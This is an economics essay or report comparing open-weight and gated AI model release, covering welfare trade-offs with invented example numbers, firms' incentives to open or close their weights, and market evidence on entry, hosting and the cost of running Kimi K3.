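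Boudreau's later work on early mobile computing, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, suggests that platform owners could combine openness with control. Most of the successful ones let outside developers in while still coordinating the whole system. In *Opening Platforms*, Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) similarly expected platforms of all kinds to drift towards centralised control of the technology, with several firms sharing the work of serving users. Kimi K3 looks a bit like this, since Moonshot sets the licence terms and several companies host the model. But a licence gives Moonshot much weaker control than owning the only copy would.

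### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gated access resembles what Boudreau calls granting access, because others can build on a model that the developer keeps. Open weights resemble giving up control. If these parallels were exact, a hosted interface would capture most of the possible innovation and publishing the weights would add little, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

Publishing a model's weights gives up control, but it also widens access. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company has no useful access to a hosted model, and it gains access when the weights are released. A business can fine-tune a hosted model only in the ways the provider offers. Part of what open weights add is therefore wider access, which had the large effect in handhelds.

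Gated access also varies widely in how open it is. An interface that anyone with a payment card can use is about as open as a controlled platform gets, while Project Glasswing, with about 200 organisations, is close to the most restrictive end. Boudreau's fivefold figure is for granting *greater* access, so it is much stronger evidence for an interface open to any paying user than for vetting.

Giving up control of a model may also differ from giving up control of an operating system. An owner that gives up control of an operating system may lose its say over later versions. Moonshot can never recall K3, but it alone still decides what its next model will be and whether to publish it.

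Boudreau counted new handheld devices. More handhelds usually benefit someone and rarely harm anyone else, so the count is a decent proxy for welfare. A count of new applications built on AI models is a worse proxy, because some adopters will use the models to harm third parties.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The following example puts entry and harm into one calculation. All its numbers are invented, and they were chosen to be easy to check.

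There are 1,000 potential application developers. Their costs of entering the market are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. Each application earns $80,000 and gives its users another $50,000 of surplus, the amount they would have been willing to pay beyond the price.

Under open release, an application developer buys hosting at cost for $10,000. That leaves $70,000, so the 700 developers with entry costs below $70,000 enter. Their entry costs average $35,000. The average application therefore adds $80,000 + $50,000 − $10,000 − $35,000 = $85,000 to welfare, and all 700 add $59.5m.

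Under gated access, the model developer charges each application developer a fee of $30,000, of which $10,000 covers hosting. Vetting, record-keeping and other compliance cost the application developer another $10,000. That leaves $80,000 − $30,000 − $10,000 = $40,000, so 400 application developers enter, at an average entry cost of $20,000. The other $20,000 of the fee is a transfer to the model developer and doesn't change the total gain. Each application therefore adds an average of $80,000 + $50,000 − $10,000 − $10,000 − $20,000 = $90,000, and all 400 add $36m.

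| | Open | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Application developers who enter | 700 | 400 |
| Their combined profit | $24.5m | $8m |
| Users' surplus | $35m | $20m |
| Model developer's profit | $0 | $8m |
| Welfare before harm | $59.5m | $36m |
| Harmful users | 20 | 2 |

Open release is ahead of gated release by $23.5m before subtracting harm. Of this, $19.5m comes from the 300 applications that exist only under open release, and $4m is the compliance cost that the other 400 avoid.

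Now suppose that 20 people use the model to harm outsiders under open release, and that gating stops 18 of them. Open release is still better as long as those 18 do less than $23.5m of damage in total, or about $1.31m each. If each harmful user does $1m of damage, welfare after harm is $39.5m with open weights and $34m with a gate. If each does $2m, welfare is $19.5m with open weights and $32m with a gate.

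This assumes that the 18 people give up when they can't get the model. If half of them find a substitute and do the same damage with it, gating prevents only nine people's harm, and the threshold doubles to about $2.61m. If each harmful user does $2m of damage, open release is then better again, yielding $19.5m against $14m for gating. A regulator who knows how much damage harmful users do could still choose wrongly without knowing what those users would do without the model.

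Users' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, matters about as much and is hard to measure because it never appears as a payment. If it were zero, the threshold without substitutes would fall from $1.31m to about $470,000.

In this example, about half of the gap between the regimes comes from the model developer's high price rather than from vetting. If the model developer kept the gate but charged only the $10,000 cost of hosting, 600 application developers would enter and welfare before harm would be $48m. Open release would then be better only if each of the 18 did less than about $640,000 of harm. A safety argument for the gate therefore does not justify the fee.

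A gated platform could do better than open release here by treating application developers the way Sony treated gamers. Suppose the model developer gave them free hosting and paid each one $30,000 to enter. All 1,000 would enter, and welfare before harm would be $60m, slightly more than with open weights. This would cost the model developer $40m, which it would have to collect from users out of their $50m of surplus without driving any of them away. That would be difficult, especially for a company whose only customers are the application developers.

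### What the model developer would choose

The welfare figures do not appear in the model developer's accounts. Gating earns it $20,000 from each of 400 application developers, or $8m in total. If opening earns it nothing, it gates, even if the model is completely harmless and society loses $23.5m.

But opening the model may earn the developer money. Suppose each business that builds on the open model also moves some of its other cloud computing to the developer, which makes $12,000 in profit from it. With 700 entrants, opening now earns $8.4m, and the developer publishes the weights. If all of this business came from a rival, the rival's loss cancels the gain and welfare is the same as before. The developer would publish even if each harmful user did $10m of damage, in which case the 18 extra harmful users would cost outsiders $180m.

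The break-even point is about $11,430 per entrant. Just below it the company gates, and just above it the company opens, and nothing about users, applications or victims has changed in between. (A company that maximised its profit from gating would actually charge $40,000 rather than $30,000. It would then admit only 300 application developers, earn $9m, and need about $12,860 per entrant before it preferred to open.)

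*Who Does Withholding Delay?* defines the developer's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears itself. In the example that share is zero, though reputation and liability law might raise it somewhat. The developer also ignores most of the benefit to users and application developers, so it can err in either direction.

Some economists expect firms to err mainly in one direction, by shutting out more people than is best for society. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, reach this conclusion about language models, as Parker and Van Alstyne did about platforms. But Zhang and Zhang assume that benefits to outsiders increase with openness, while harm to outsiders increases with a model's use and market share and not directly with openness. If publishing the weights also makes each use more dangerous, for example because people can remove the model's refusals, their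 conclusion no longer follows.

They also use an index to score five model families on how much each resembles a public good, from 0.767 for Llama down to 0.383 for ChatGPT. The index gives equal weight to spare capacity, ease of access and net benefit to outsiders. They acknowledge that a weighting that favors legal openness could put Qwen first. The index can describe how models differ, but it isn't in dollars, so it can't show whether the gains from opening a model exceed the harm.

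### What the example leaves out

Each application in the example earns $80,000 regardless of how many others enter. In a real two-sided market, more applications would attract more users, and each application would earn more. Suppose that every application after the 400th raises each application's earnings by $50. Nothing changes under gating, where only 400 enter. Under open release, the extra earnings attract more developers, who raise earnings further, until all 1,000 have entered and each application earns $110,000. Welfare before harm rises to $100m, and the threshold rises from $1.31m to about $3.6m per harmful user.

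Entry could also add less to welfare than the example suggests. If many of the new applications were near-copies competing for the same clinics, each would earn less, and some of its earnings would come from business taken from the others.

Averages also hide rare catastrophes. Suppose most harmful users do little damage but each has a small chance of causing a $5bn disaster. Open release is better if that chance is one in 10,000, for an expected harm of $500,000 each, but gating is better if it is one in 1,000, for an expected harm of $5m each. Nobody can measure such small probabilities from past cases, because there would be very few or none. A certain loss of $5m and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5bn also have the same expected value, but many people would not consider them equally bad. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* handles part of this by subtracting a separate one-time loss for releases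 that cannot be withdrawn, but the analyst has to supply the size of that loss.

The example also assumes that the model already exists. Suppose training it cost $7m. A company that expects to gate it and earn $8m will train it, and society ends up with $29m before harm. A company that has to publish it and expects to earn nothing won't train it, and society gets nothing, even though open release would have been worth $52.5m. The $20,000 margin that keeps 200 businesses out may therefore also pay for the model. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the margin is necessary, especially since companies also set their prices and openness with future rivals in mind. Open-weight models exist, so some developers must expect to recover their costs another way or have investors willing to wait.

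## Why companies open or close their weights

Economists have modelled several ways a company could profit from publishing its weights. They have also studied the effects of a government forcing companies to be more open than they would choose to be, which depend largely on how companies change their prices in response.

### Profiting from a free model

A company can sell access to its model, or it can give the model away and sell a service that goes with it, such as hosting or enterprise support. According to Leisten's economic analysis *Open (?) AI* (2025), as summarised in Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), giving the model away pays if the service is profitable enough and free access leads to enough new applications whose makers need the service. Alibaba's hosting business for its Qwen models fits this description, and Xu and colleagues add that IBM does the same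 with its Granite models. But other cloud companies can also host a published model, so the developer needs to be better or cheaper at hosting, or to have a licence like Moonshot's that makes large hosts negotiate.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, considers another benefit of publishing a model, which is that outsiders improve it and the company's own products get better sooner as a result. Selling access brings in money immediately but forgoes this help. Mark Zuckerberg gave roughly this reason in 2023, when he said that Meta wanted to build generative AI into all its products and did not expect large revenue from Llama in the near term. Habibi also found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released the first Llama. This shows that outsiders respond to a release, but it does not measure how much Meta gained from their work.

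In Habibi's analysis, the companies most likely to publish own a substantial share of the applications that could use the model, but not nearly all of them. In a simplified example with invented numbers, outsiders' improvements are worth up to $100m across all applications and their licence fees up to $20m, and both shrink in proportion as outsiders own fewer applications. A company that publishes gives up the fees and gains only from improvements to its own applications. With 10% of the applications, it gains $9m and gives up $18m, so it keeps the model closed. With 60%, it gains $24m and gives up $8m. With 95%, it gives up only $1m but gains less than $5m, because hardly anyone outside the company is left to improve the model. The difference may not cover the cost of preparing a release.

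A developer with a large lead over open rivals has a reason to keep its weights closed, since customers will pay for quality they can't get free. Habibi compared major models' benchmark scores with their developers' release decisions and found that a 10-point lead over the best open model, on a 100-point scale, went with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Big technology companies were more likely to publish their weights than other for-profit developers. Habibi finished the paper in January 2025, the month DeepSeek published R1, so the data don't include the strong Chinese models that followed. One exception to the tendency is Kimi K3, which Moonshot published even though, as Xu and colleagues report, independent testers placed it near GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

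Habibi also points out that a company with a wide lead can gain from making the open-source community less effective, because this slows its open rivals. Leading closed developers therefore have a commercial reason to call for limits on open releases.

### Competing to keep an application developer

Openness can also help a company's customers leave. Xu and colleagues analyse this in a two-period game, which they revised in November 2026. In the first period, the only company supplying a model chooses a high or low licence fee and how open to make the model. An application developer then decides how much effort to put into adapting it, and people use better applications more. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the developer either stays or switches.

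Openness in this game is a scale that covers weights, documentation, software tools, stable interfaces and licence terms, all of which can make a model cheaper to adapt. The fee is what the application developer pays the company to run the model, so a fully open model can still carry a high fee.

In the first period of the game, the application developer pays *cQ*²/(1 + openness) to reach quality *Q*, where *c* is a constant. Doubling the quality quadruples the cost, and greater openness lowers the cost of any given quality. Use of the application equals its quality in the game, so *Q* measures both.

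By the second period, the application developer has learned how its current model behaves, where it fails and how to test it, which makes that model easier to adapt again. This experience is worth *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is first-period use and *k* is a learning rate. An application developer that switches loses this advantage but can reuse the tools and documentation that the original company made public, which are worth more if the company was more open. The application developer stays if *kQ*₁ is at least as large as first-period openness.

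In the strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest, the company accepts that it will lose its customer, the application developer. It opens the model fully, because openness increases use, and charges the high fee while it still can. Under Defend, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the developer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use that the developer gains a lot of experience. The company can then be fairly open and still keep its customer.

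Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the application developer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. Their formulas give the following results:

| Learning rate *k* | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Company's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
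| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.10, experience counts for so little that the company could keep its customer at the high fee only by cutting openness to 0.14. It would then earn 6.8, less than it gets from Harvest. Defend becomes better than Harvest once the rate passes 0.192, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32. As the rate rises further, the same amount of use ties the customer more closely, so the company can increase openness a little. At 0.237, it becomes worth cutting the fee to build up experience faster, and openness jumps from 0.42 to 1.14. Openness therefore first falls and then rises as the learning rate increases. With other fees or revenues, one or two of the strategies may never be worth using.

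Nobody has measured the learning rate. Xu and colleagues suggest giving application teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measuring how long new work takes and how much it costs on that model and on a rival's. Until someone does this, it is hard to tell which strategy a real company is following. A company might combine low fees with good public tools because it is following Dominate, or because it makes its money on something else.

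### When compulsory openness backfires

If a law requires full openness, a company that had chosen Harvest carries on as before. A company that had chosen Defend keeps its high fee but has to open its model. This makes both its model and the rival's cheaper to adapt, so welfare rises.

Under Dominate, the company charges a low fee so that its customer will gain experience and stay. With the full openness the law requires, the customer will leave anyway, so the company raises the fee. The law lowers welfare if the harm from the higher fee in the first period outweighs the benefit of easier switching in the second. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

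In the paper's example, a mandate to make the model more open raises the first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5 when the learning rate is 0.26. Use falls from 5.4 to 3.1 despite the greater openness. First-period welfare falls from 29.6 to 16.6 and second-period welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5, for a net loss of 4.6, or about 3%. At a learning rate of 0.25, the same mandate raises total welfare because the company starts out less open and the second-period gain is larger.

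In this example, the trap occurs only at learning rates from about 0.257 to 0.267. Above that range, the customer would stay even with full openness, so the company would no longer have to abandon the low fee. The trap reduces welfare by at most about 9%, whereas at a rate of 0.20, where the company would otherwise choose Defend, the mandate nearly triples welfare. These results depend on numbers that Xu and colleagues chose for illustration, so they are weak evidence of the size of real effects, but they do show that the trap needs rather special conditions.

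Small changes to the model's assumptions can remove the welfare loss from the mandate. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues lower the high fee to 2.25 and add a computing cost for each unit of use. At a learning rate of 0.26, the mandate lowers welfare by about 2% if computing is free, but raises it by about 11% if computing costs 0.25, which is 5% of the application developer's revenue. The cost reduces use and therefore experience, so a company following the Dominate strategy has to be less open to keep its customer, and the mandate increases openness by more.

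In another appendix, the rival must pay to enter the market. If entry is fairly expensive, the company can be just closed enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in the second period too. In the main example, a mandate that ends this exclusion raises welfare even after subtracting the rival's entry cost. If entry is cheap, the entry cost slightly widens the trap, because the mandate makes the rival spend money it otherwise wouldn't.

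The trap also depends on experience with one model being of little use with another. If some of that experience is portable, the company has more trouble keeping its customer and may drop the low fee even without a mandate. In the main example, the trap disappears once the portable learning rate exceeds about 0.005, roughly 2% of the learning rate for the same model. (The 2% is a ratio of coefficients, not the share of a team's know-how that is portable.) Dominate itself disappears above 0.018. The trap also disappears if public tools and documentation help with the rival's model less than two-thirds as much as Xu and colleagues assume in their main version.

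In practice, some experience surely carries over from one model to the next. A team that has collected a thousand difficult medical notes to test one model can use them to test another. But Xu and colleagues cite a survey in which technology executives said that their investments in prompts and automated workflows made switching more costly. Both can be true, since very little portability is enough to remove the trap in this example.

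Xu and colleagues also leave out other hosts and customers who run the model themselves, so in their analysis the application developer can run the first model only by paying the company that made it. If a company had to publish its weights and then raised its fee fivefold, an application developer could download the model or go to a cheaper host. The trap therefore seems more plausible for a law that makes a closed developer publish documentation and tools than for one that makes it publish weights.

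### Mergers and subsidies

Xu and colleagues use the same game to study what happens if the company buys the application developer. The merged firm pays itself no licence fee and has no reason to restrict openness, so it adapts the model more. But it stays with its own model even when the rival's would have been cheaper to adapt. If learning is strong, the application developer would have stayed with the company's model anyway, and the merger raises joint profit, consumers' gains and welfare. If learning is weak, the merger can lower all three.

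Firms can want a merger that leaves society worse off. In the main example, a merger raises the two firms' joint profit once the learning rate exceeds about 0.12, but raises welfare only above about 0.18. Between those rates, the losses to the rival and to users outweigh the merging firms' gain. Letting the merged firm use the rival's model for some of its work reduces the damage.

Subsidies for using AI can also backfire. Suppose the government pays the application developer 0.5 for each unit of use, in a version of the example with fees of 0.8 and 2.5. The extra use makes the high fee more attractive to the company, which may switch from Dominate to Defend. The application developer's net payment then rises from 0.8 to 2.0 (the 2.5 fee minus the 0.5 subsidy), and the model is less open. Welfare falls even before subtracting the cost of the subsidy.

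This happens only at learning rates between about 0.180 and 0.187. At much lower rates, from about 0.050 to 0.066, the subsidy moves the company from Defend to Harvest, and the two model developers, the application developer and the users all gain, though perhaps by less than the subsidy costs. Outside these two bands, the company keeps its strategy and the subsidy only makes the model cheaper to use. To avoid the bad case, an agency would have to watch fees and openness after the subsidy began.

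### Legal definitions of open source

Governments can also encourage openness by giving legal exemptions to models that count as open source, as the EU's AI Act does. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how the definition of open source changes what companies release. It extends the game in *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), in which a model developer and application developers bargain over revenue and then take turns investing in quality. Each application developer either improves the model, sells it as it is or stays out.

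In the newer game, the model already has quality *q*, and the two developers first bargain over the model developer's share of revenue, *d*. The model developer then chooses openness *x*, from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, without restrictions). Finally, the application developer improves the model to quality *Q*, which also equals total revenue. If openness is below the legal threshold *t*, the model developer pays a penalty *p*, which represents the cost of the duties that open-source models are exempt from.

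| | Revenue | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | [*gx* + *d*(1 − *x*)]*Q* | *qx* + *cQ*(1 − *x*), plus *p* if *x* < *t* |
| Application developer | [1 − *d*(1 − *x*)]*Q* | (*Q* − *q*)²/*x* + *cQx* |

As the model becomes more open, its developer trades its share of revenue for a smaller gain in reputation (*g*). It also spends more on documentation and safety work (*qx*). The application developer can improve an open model more cheaply, but pays more of the running cost (*c*).

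If the model is weak, a penalty can make both sides better off. Qiu and colleagues give an example with a starting quality of 0.1, where an unregulated developer keeps the model almost closed and the two sides earn 0.047 and 0.049. If they instead agreed that the developer would open the model halfway and take a 90% share in the bargain, the application developer would raise the model's quality to 0.24, and by the formulas above they would earn 0.067 and 0.092. But once the developer had secured its 90% share, it could earn 0.089 by keeping the model closed, so the application developer would have no reason to trust the deal. A penalty of just over 0.022 for falling below an openness threshold of one half would make the developer's promise credible.

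For a model ten times as good, achieving the same result takes a penalty of about 0.83, 37 times as high. The model developer's payoff falls from 0.49 to 0.06 and the application developer's rises from 0.49 to 0.58, so their combined payoff falls by about a third. If the penalty is too low to change the model developer's decision, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the model developer withdraws the model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust penalties to a model's quality and running costs.

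Part of this result comes from assuming that opening a model completely costs its developer *q*, as much as the unimproved model earns in total revenue. This seems too strong, because documentation and safety work for a successful model probably cost far less. With a smaller release cost, a good model would need a lower penalty, and opening it would destroy less value. The developer would still lose licence revenue, so the general point that better models are harder to open by regulation probably still holds.

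### Evidence from Hugging Face

Jamison and Yu tried to estimate how companies weigh present and future gains from openness. They collected monthly counts of developers building on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, from July 2023 to October 2025. They rated each model's openness by averaging scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its weights, licence, data, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 0.92 and Mistral-Large-2411 scored 0.42.

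Jamison and Yu first estimated how openness affects adoption. For a model of median quality, raising the openness score by 0.1 attracts nearly 50% more developers. The effect shrinks as models improve, and turns negative for the best models in the sample. They suggest this is because large models need such expensive hardware that few people can benefit from the openness.

Having a hundred more developers build on a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next generation's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. This would be a large benefit, but the estimate is imprecise and rests on 62 pairs of successive models. Companies that attract many developers may also be better at making models for other reasons.

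Finally, Jamison and Yu assumed that each company chooses the level of openness that maximises its profit. At that level, the present and future benefits of being slightly more open equal the cost. They found that the immediate benefits covered less than half of the cost, and attributed the rest to future benefits, when better models would attract more developers and revenue. Of the four companies they compared, only Qwen had a clearly positive short-run benefit, which makes sense for a company with a cloud business to promote.

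The conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the cost of openness. They had no accounts showing what openness costs or earns a company. Instead, they set the short-run value of each adopter to 2.5, ignored future benefits, and looked for the costs that best explained the observed openness. Holding those costs fixed, they then re-estimated the short-run value and got 0.03, about one-eightieth of the starting value. When they repeated the process with the new value, the results were unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the estimates greatly, though the short-run value stayed small.

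This method requires benefits to equal costs, so any shortfall in the short-run benefit counts as future value. A company that published for prestige, because its government encouraged it, or by mistake would look like one investing in the future. Jamison and Yu also assume that openness doesn't directly increase current revenue from services such as hosting, which is the channel Leisten emphasises.

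The openness score has problems too. Models score lower if they are hard to fine-tune on ordinary hardware, so the score partly measures size. DeepSeek-R1 gets half marks for its licence, although Xu and colleagues report that it uses the MIT licence, which should earn full marks under Jamison and Yu's rules. More importantly, every model in the sample gets full marks for weights, so the study can help explain why some open-weight models come with better licences and documentation than others, but not why a company publishes weights.

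The data give some support to the idea that companies become less open near the frontier. Openness scores fall as models approach the best one available, as Habibi's analysis would predict. But Jamison and Yu estimated the separate cost of being open near the frontier at about zero. They think their adoption estimates had already captured the effect, so this is not good evidence that the cost is absent.

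### Misuse in these analyses

None of these economists accounts for harm from misuse. Jamison and Yu's cost of openness covers imitation by competitors, and Qiu and colleagues include a developer's spending on safety but not harm to others. Xu and colleagues count the gains to the two model developers, the application developer and its users, but acknowledge that a full evaluation of a mandate would have to include safety.

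Including harm to third parties could reverse some of their results. At a learning rate of 0.20, the mandate in the main example raises welfare from 56 to 154. If the extra openness harmed third parties by more than 98, the mandate would be a mistake even though it avoids the trap. Harm would also make Harvest look worse, since a company that expects to lose its customer opens its model completely, however dangerous it is.

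## Which businesses can enter the market under each regime

A business can enter the AI market by building an application on an existing model, by hosting a model that another company trained, or by training its own frontier model. Open weights make applications cheaper to build, though perhaps not by much, and they make independent hosting possible. Their effect on entry by training is harder to judge, because a new developer can build on a free model but must also compete with it.

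### Building applications

An application developer needs little money to start under either regime, because it can open an account with a provider or hosting company and pay by the token. The regimes differ more in what happens if that company later raises its price or withdraws access. With a gated model, the developer may have to rebuild its product on a different model. With open weights, it can move the same model to another host, where its prompts and tests should still work. Being able to switch also gives it some bargaining power with its current host.

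Open models also cost less to run. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) combined benchmark scores with price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers buy access to models from most companies. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average and scored about 10% higher. The best open models usually caught up within three to six months, yet closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue.

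Some OpenRouter customers bought a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculated that switching would have saved these customers $104m to $146m in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending on the platform. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so they scaled the result up using three estimates of the market's size. This gave unclaimed savings of $20.1bn to $48.3bn a year, with $24.8bn as their preferred estimate.

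That figure is not a welfare gain, since what customers save by paying a lower price is the closed providers' loss. Welfare rises only if the lower price leads to more use, or if the open model really does suit the customer better. The scaling also assumes that customers elsewhere choose much as OpenRouter's do, although large companies often negotiate their own contracts. And customers may have good reasons to avoid the cheaper model, such as the cost of switching, doubts about reliability or reluctance to use a Chinese model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they cannot separate these reasons. On the other hand, they leave out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines, where open weights may be most valuable. (Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.)

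More recent data from the same marketplace suggest that customers care a great deal about quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026. It estimates that a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen, while a 10% price cut raises it by only 7% to 20%. This could explain why closed models with a small lead keep most of their customers, but not why anyone pays more for a model that scores worse.

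Use of open-weight models was growing. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Use jumped when strong open models were released and remained high afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign that businesses were using these models in real products. That seems plausible, but they saw only metadata, not the content of requests. They also work for OpenRouter, which sells easy switching between models, and the venture capital firm a16z, and both employers benefit if the market looks lively.

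A share of tokens also doesn't count businesses. One large programming tool can use more tokens than a thousand small clinics.

### Do open weights create start-ups?

Several studies count new businesses, but they study the arrival of ChatGPT, a gated product. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarises two of them. Marchesi and Tang estimate that firm formation rose by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a firm. Bena, Bian and Giannetti find about 20% more start-ups in industries whose tasks are more exposed to AI, and the new firms are smaller. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses the registration records of 12.8 million new firms in China. It finds that registrations rose substantially after ChatGPT's launch, mostly in regions with more AI expertise, and that small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase.

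These results show that many firms can enter the market while a model is gated, at least when anyone can sign up. They provide little evidence about vetted access. None of the studies compares open with gated release, and none identifies a causal effect of open weights on start-up formation. They also count every new firm, including businesses such as bakeries whose owners used a chatbot to write the business plan. A better test would be whether, after a strong open-weight model came out, start-ups increased more in fields such as medicine and law, where many firms can't send their data to an outside provider, than in other fields.

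### When the supplier is also a competitor

An application developer faces more risk from a supplier that sells a competing product. Anthropic, for instance, sells a programming assistant called Claude Code and also sells model access to companies with competing assistants. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a company uses its control of an important input to shut out rivals that depend on it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026) models a form of foreclosure in which the provider gives rivals slower responses, lower input limits or fewer features than it gives its own application, without changing prices.

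In Besanson's model, a single provider supplies every application developer and also has an application of its own. An application's quality depends partly on the service it gets from the provider and partly on its developer's own work. If the provider serves its rivals badly, some of their users move to its application. But some rivals also give up or change supplier, and the provider loses their fees. It favours its own application if

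*αmS*(1 − *S* + *s*) > *pρη*/*q*

The left side is the gain from attracting users. It depends on how much the service matters to an application's quality (*α*), the provider's profit margin on its own application (*m*), and the market shares of that application (*S*) and of each rival (*s*). The right side is the lost fee revenue, which depends on the fee (*p*), the chance that a rival enters (*ρ*), how strongly rivals react to worse service (*η*), and the quality of service they get (*q*).

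For example, let the service account for 60% of an application's quality, and give the provider's application 40% of the market and each rival 10%. If a 10% drop in service quality drives away 5% of rivals, the provider gives itself a service quality of 0.90 and its rivals 0.60. If the same drop would drive away 10% of them, the rivals get about 0.88. (These invented numbers assume a margin of 1.67, a fee of 0.3, an 80% chance of entry and a cost parameter of 0.267, and they hold market shares fixed.)

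Open weights should protect application developers, even those who never use open models. A provider has little to gain from serving a customer badly if that customer can switch to an open model that is nearly as good. Besanson makes a similar point about software that routes requests between several providers.

This protection is weaker when a provider keeps its best model from rivals altogether. Besanson added this case after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 while restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Competition between ordinary models does not erode the advantage of organisations with access to the better one. Foreclosure may also be hard to distinguish from caution, because a provider that restricts a dangerous model for good reasons still leaves its partners with a better model than their competitors have.

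Besanson shows when a provider would gain from such conduct, not that any provider engages in it. Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives in the paper's analysis, but that result depends on parameter values that Besanson chose rather than estimated. In practice, application developers can also choose among several large providers. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier model on OpenRouter typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week of its arrival. It is hard for a provider to mistreat customers who switch that quickly, but these customers chose a marketplace designed for switching and may not be typical.

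### Hosting other companies' models

A company can host a gated frontier model only if the developer agrees. If the weights are open, it needs hardware and engineers but doesn't have to pay for training. Zhang and colleagues counted 41 hosts and other providers on OpenRouter in December 2024 and 74 in July 2026. In all, 128 had appeared there at some point, which suggests that many left. The typical model had only two hosts throughout this period, so an application developer who wants a particular model usually has few hosts to choose from.

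Hosts put pressure on prices. Zhang and colleagues looked at 43 open-weight models that were each sold by their developer and hosted by at least two other companies. The developer's price was typically about 3.7 times the cheapest host's. If the cheapest host just covers its costs, the typical developer's gross margin is 73%, but the figure varies from 83% for Alibaba to 19% for Moonshot and 10% for DeepSeek. The true margins are smaller if some hosts are selling at a loss to win customers, as they may be. Many customers still pay the developer's higher price, which again suggests that they value something other than price.

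Some less visible businesses adapt models for other people to run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and describes a growing layer of intermediaries that compress, fine-tune and repackage models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the study's last year, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Gated access leaves little room for such businesses because they need the weights.

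The study also found a shift towards China. American developers account for 27.5% of downloads over the whole period and Chinese developers for 6.3%, but among models created in the last year, the Chinese share was slightly higher than the American one, at 17.1% against 15.8%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. The researchers counted at most one a day per user, so a host that downloads a model once and serves a million people counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. They consider OpenRouter's figures skewed towards models that are hard to buy elsewhere. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which has an interest in the popularity of open weights. The shift is probably real, though, because both sources show it and they have different flaws.

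### Whether downloading Kimi K3 amounts to entry

A business that can download an open-weight model may still be unable to afford the hardware to run it, though supporters of open weights sometimes write as if anyone who can download a model can compete with it. Kimi K3, for example, is both very capable and very large. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, because it works more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. At the early-2025 price of $32,000 for an Nvidia H200, 64 of them cost just over $2m before servers and electricity.

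That is advice for a production service, and Northflank (2026), another cloud company, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum. The chipmaker AMD ran K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, though it was not aiming for peak performance. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with a free program, includes a configuration with two H200 servers. If each holds the usual eight chips, they would cost about $512,000 at the same price.

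Even the smaller system makes little sense for most start-ups. A start-up that sends K3 a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back pays $6,000 a month at Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out. The chips for two servers would cost as much as seven years of using the hosted model, and 64 chips would cost as much as 28 years. By then both the chips and the model would be long obsolete. Leaving aside other costs, a company that spends $200,000 a month on the hosted model could recover the cost of 64 chips in under a year, if they could handle its traffic.

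Cloud companies and some large businesses can enter the market by downloading K3, but few start-ups can. Outlook Business likewise reported that analysts expected few users to run the model themselves. A clinic that has to keep its records in-house needs a smaller model. Two of the ten most-downloaded models in the last year of Longpre and colleagues' data were text generators with a billion weights or fewer, which run on an ordinary laptop. These are much less capable than K3, so the clinic gains independence from suppliers but gets worse results.

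### Training a new frontier model

Becoming a frontier developer costs much more than a single training run. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI spent $8.3bn on computing for research and development in 2025 and Anthropic spent $4.1bn. Each figure is more than ten times the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models that company released that year. The rest went on experiments and other work that a newcomer would largely have to repeat.

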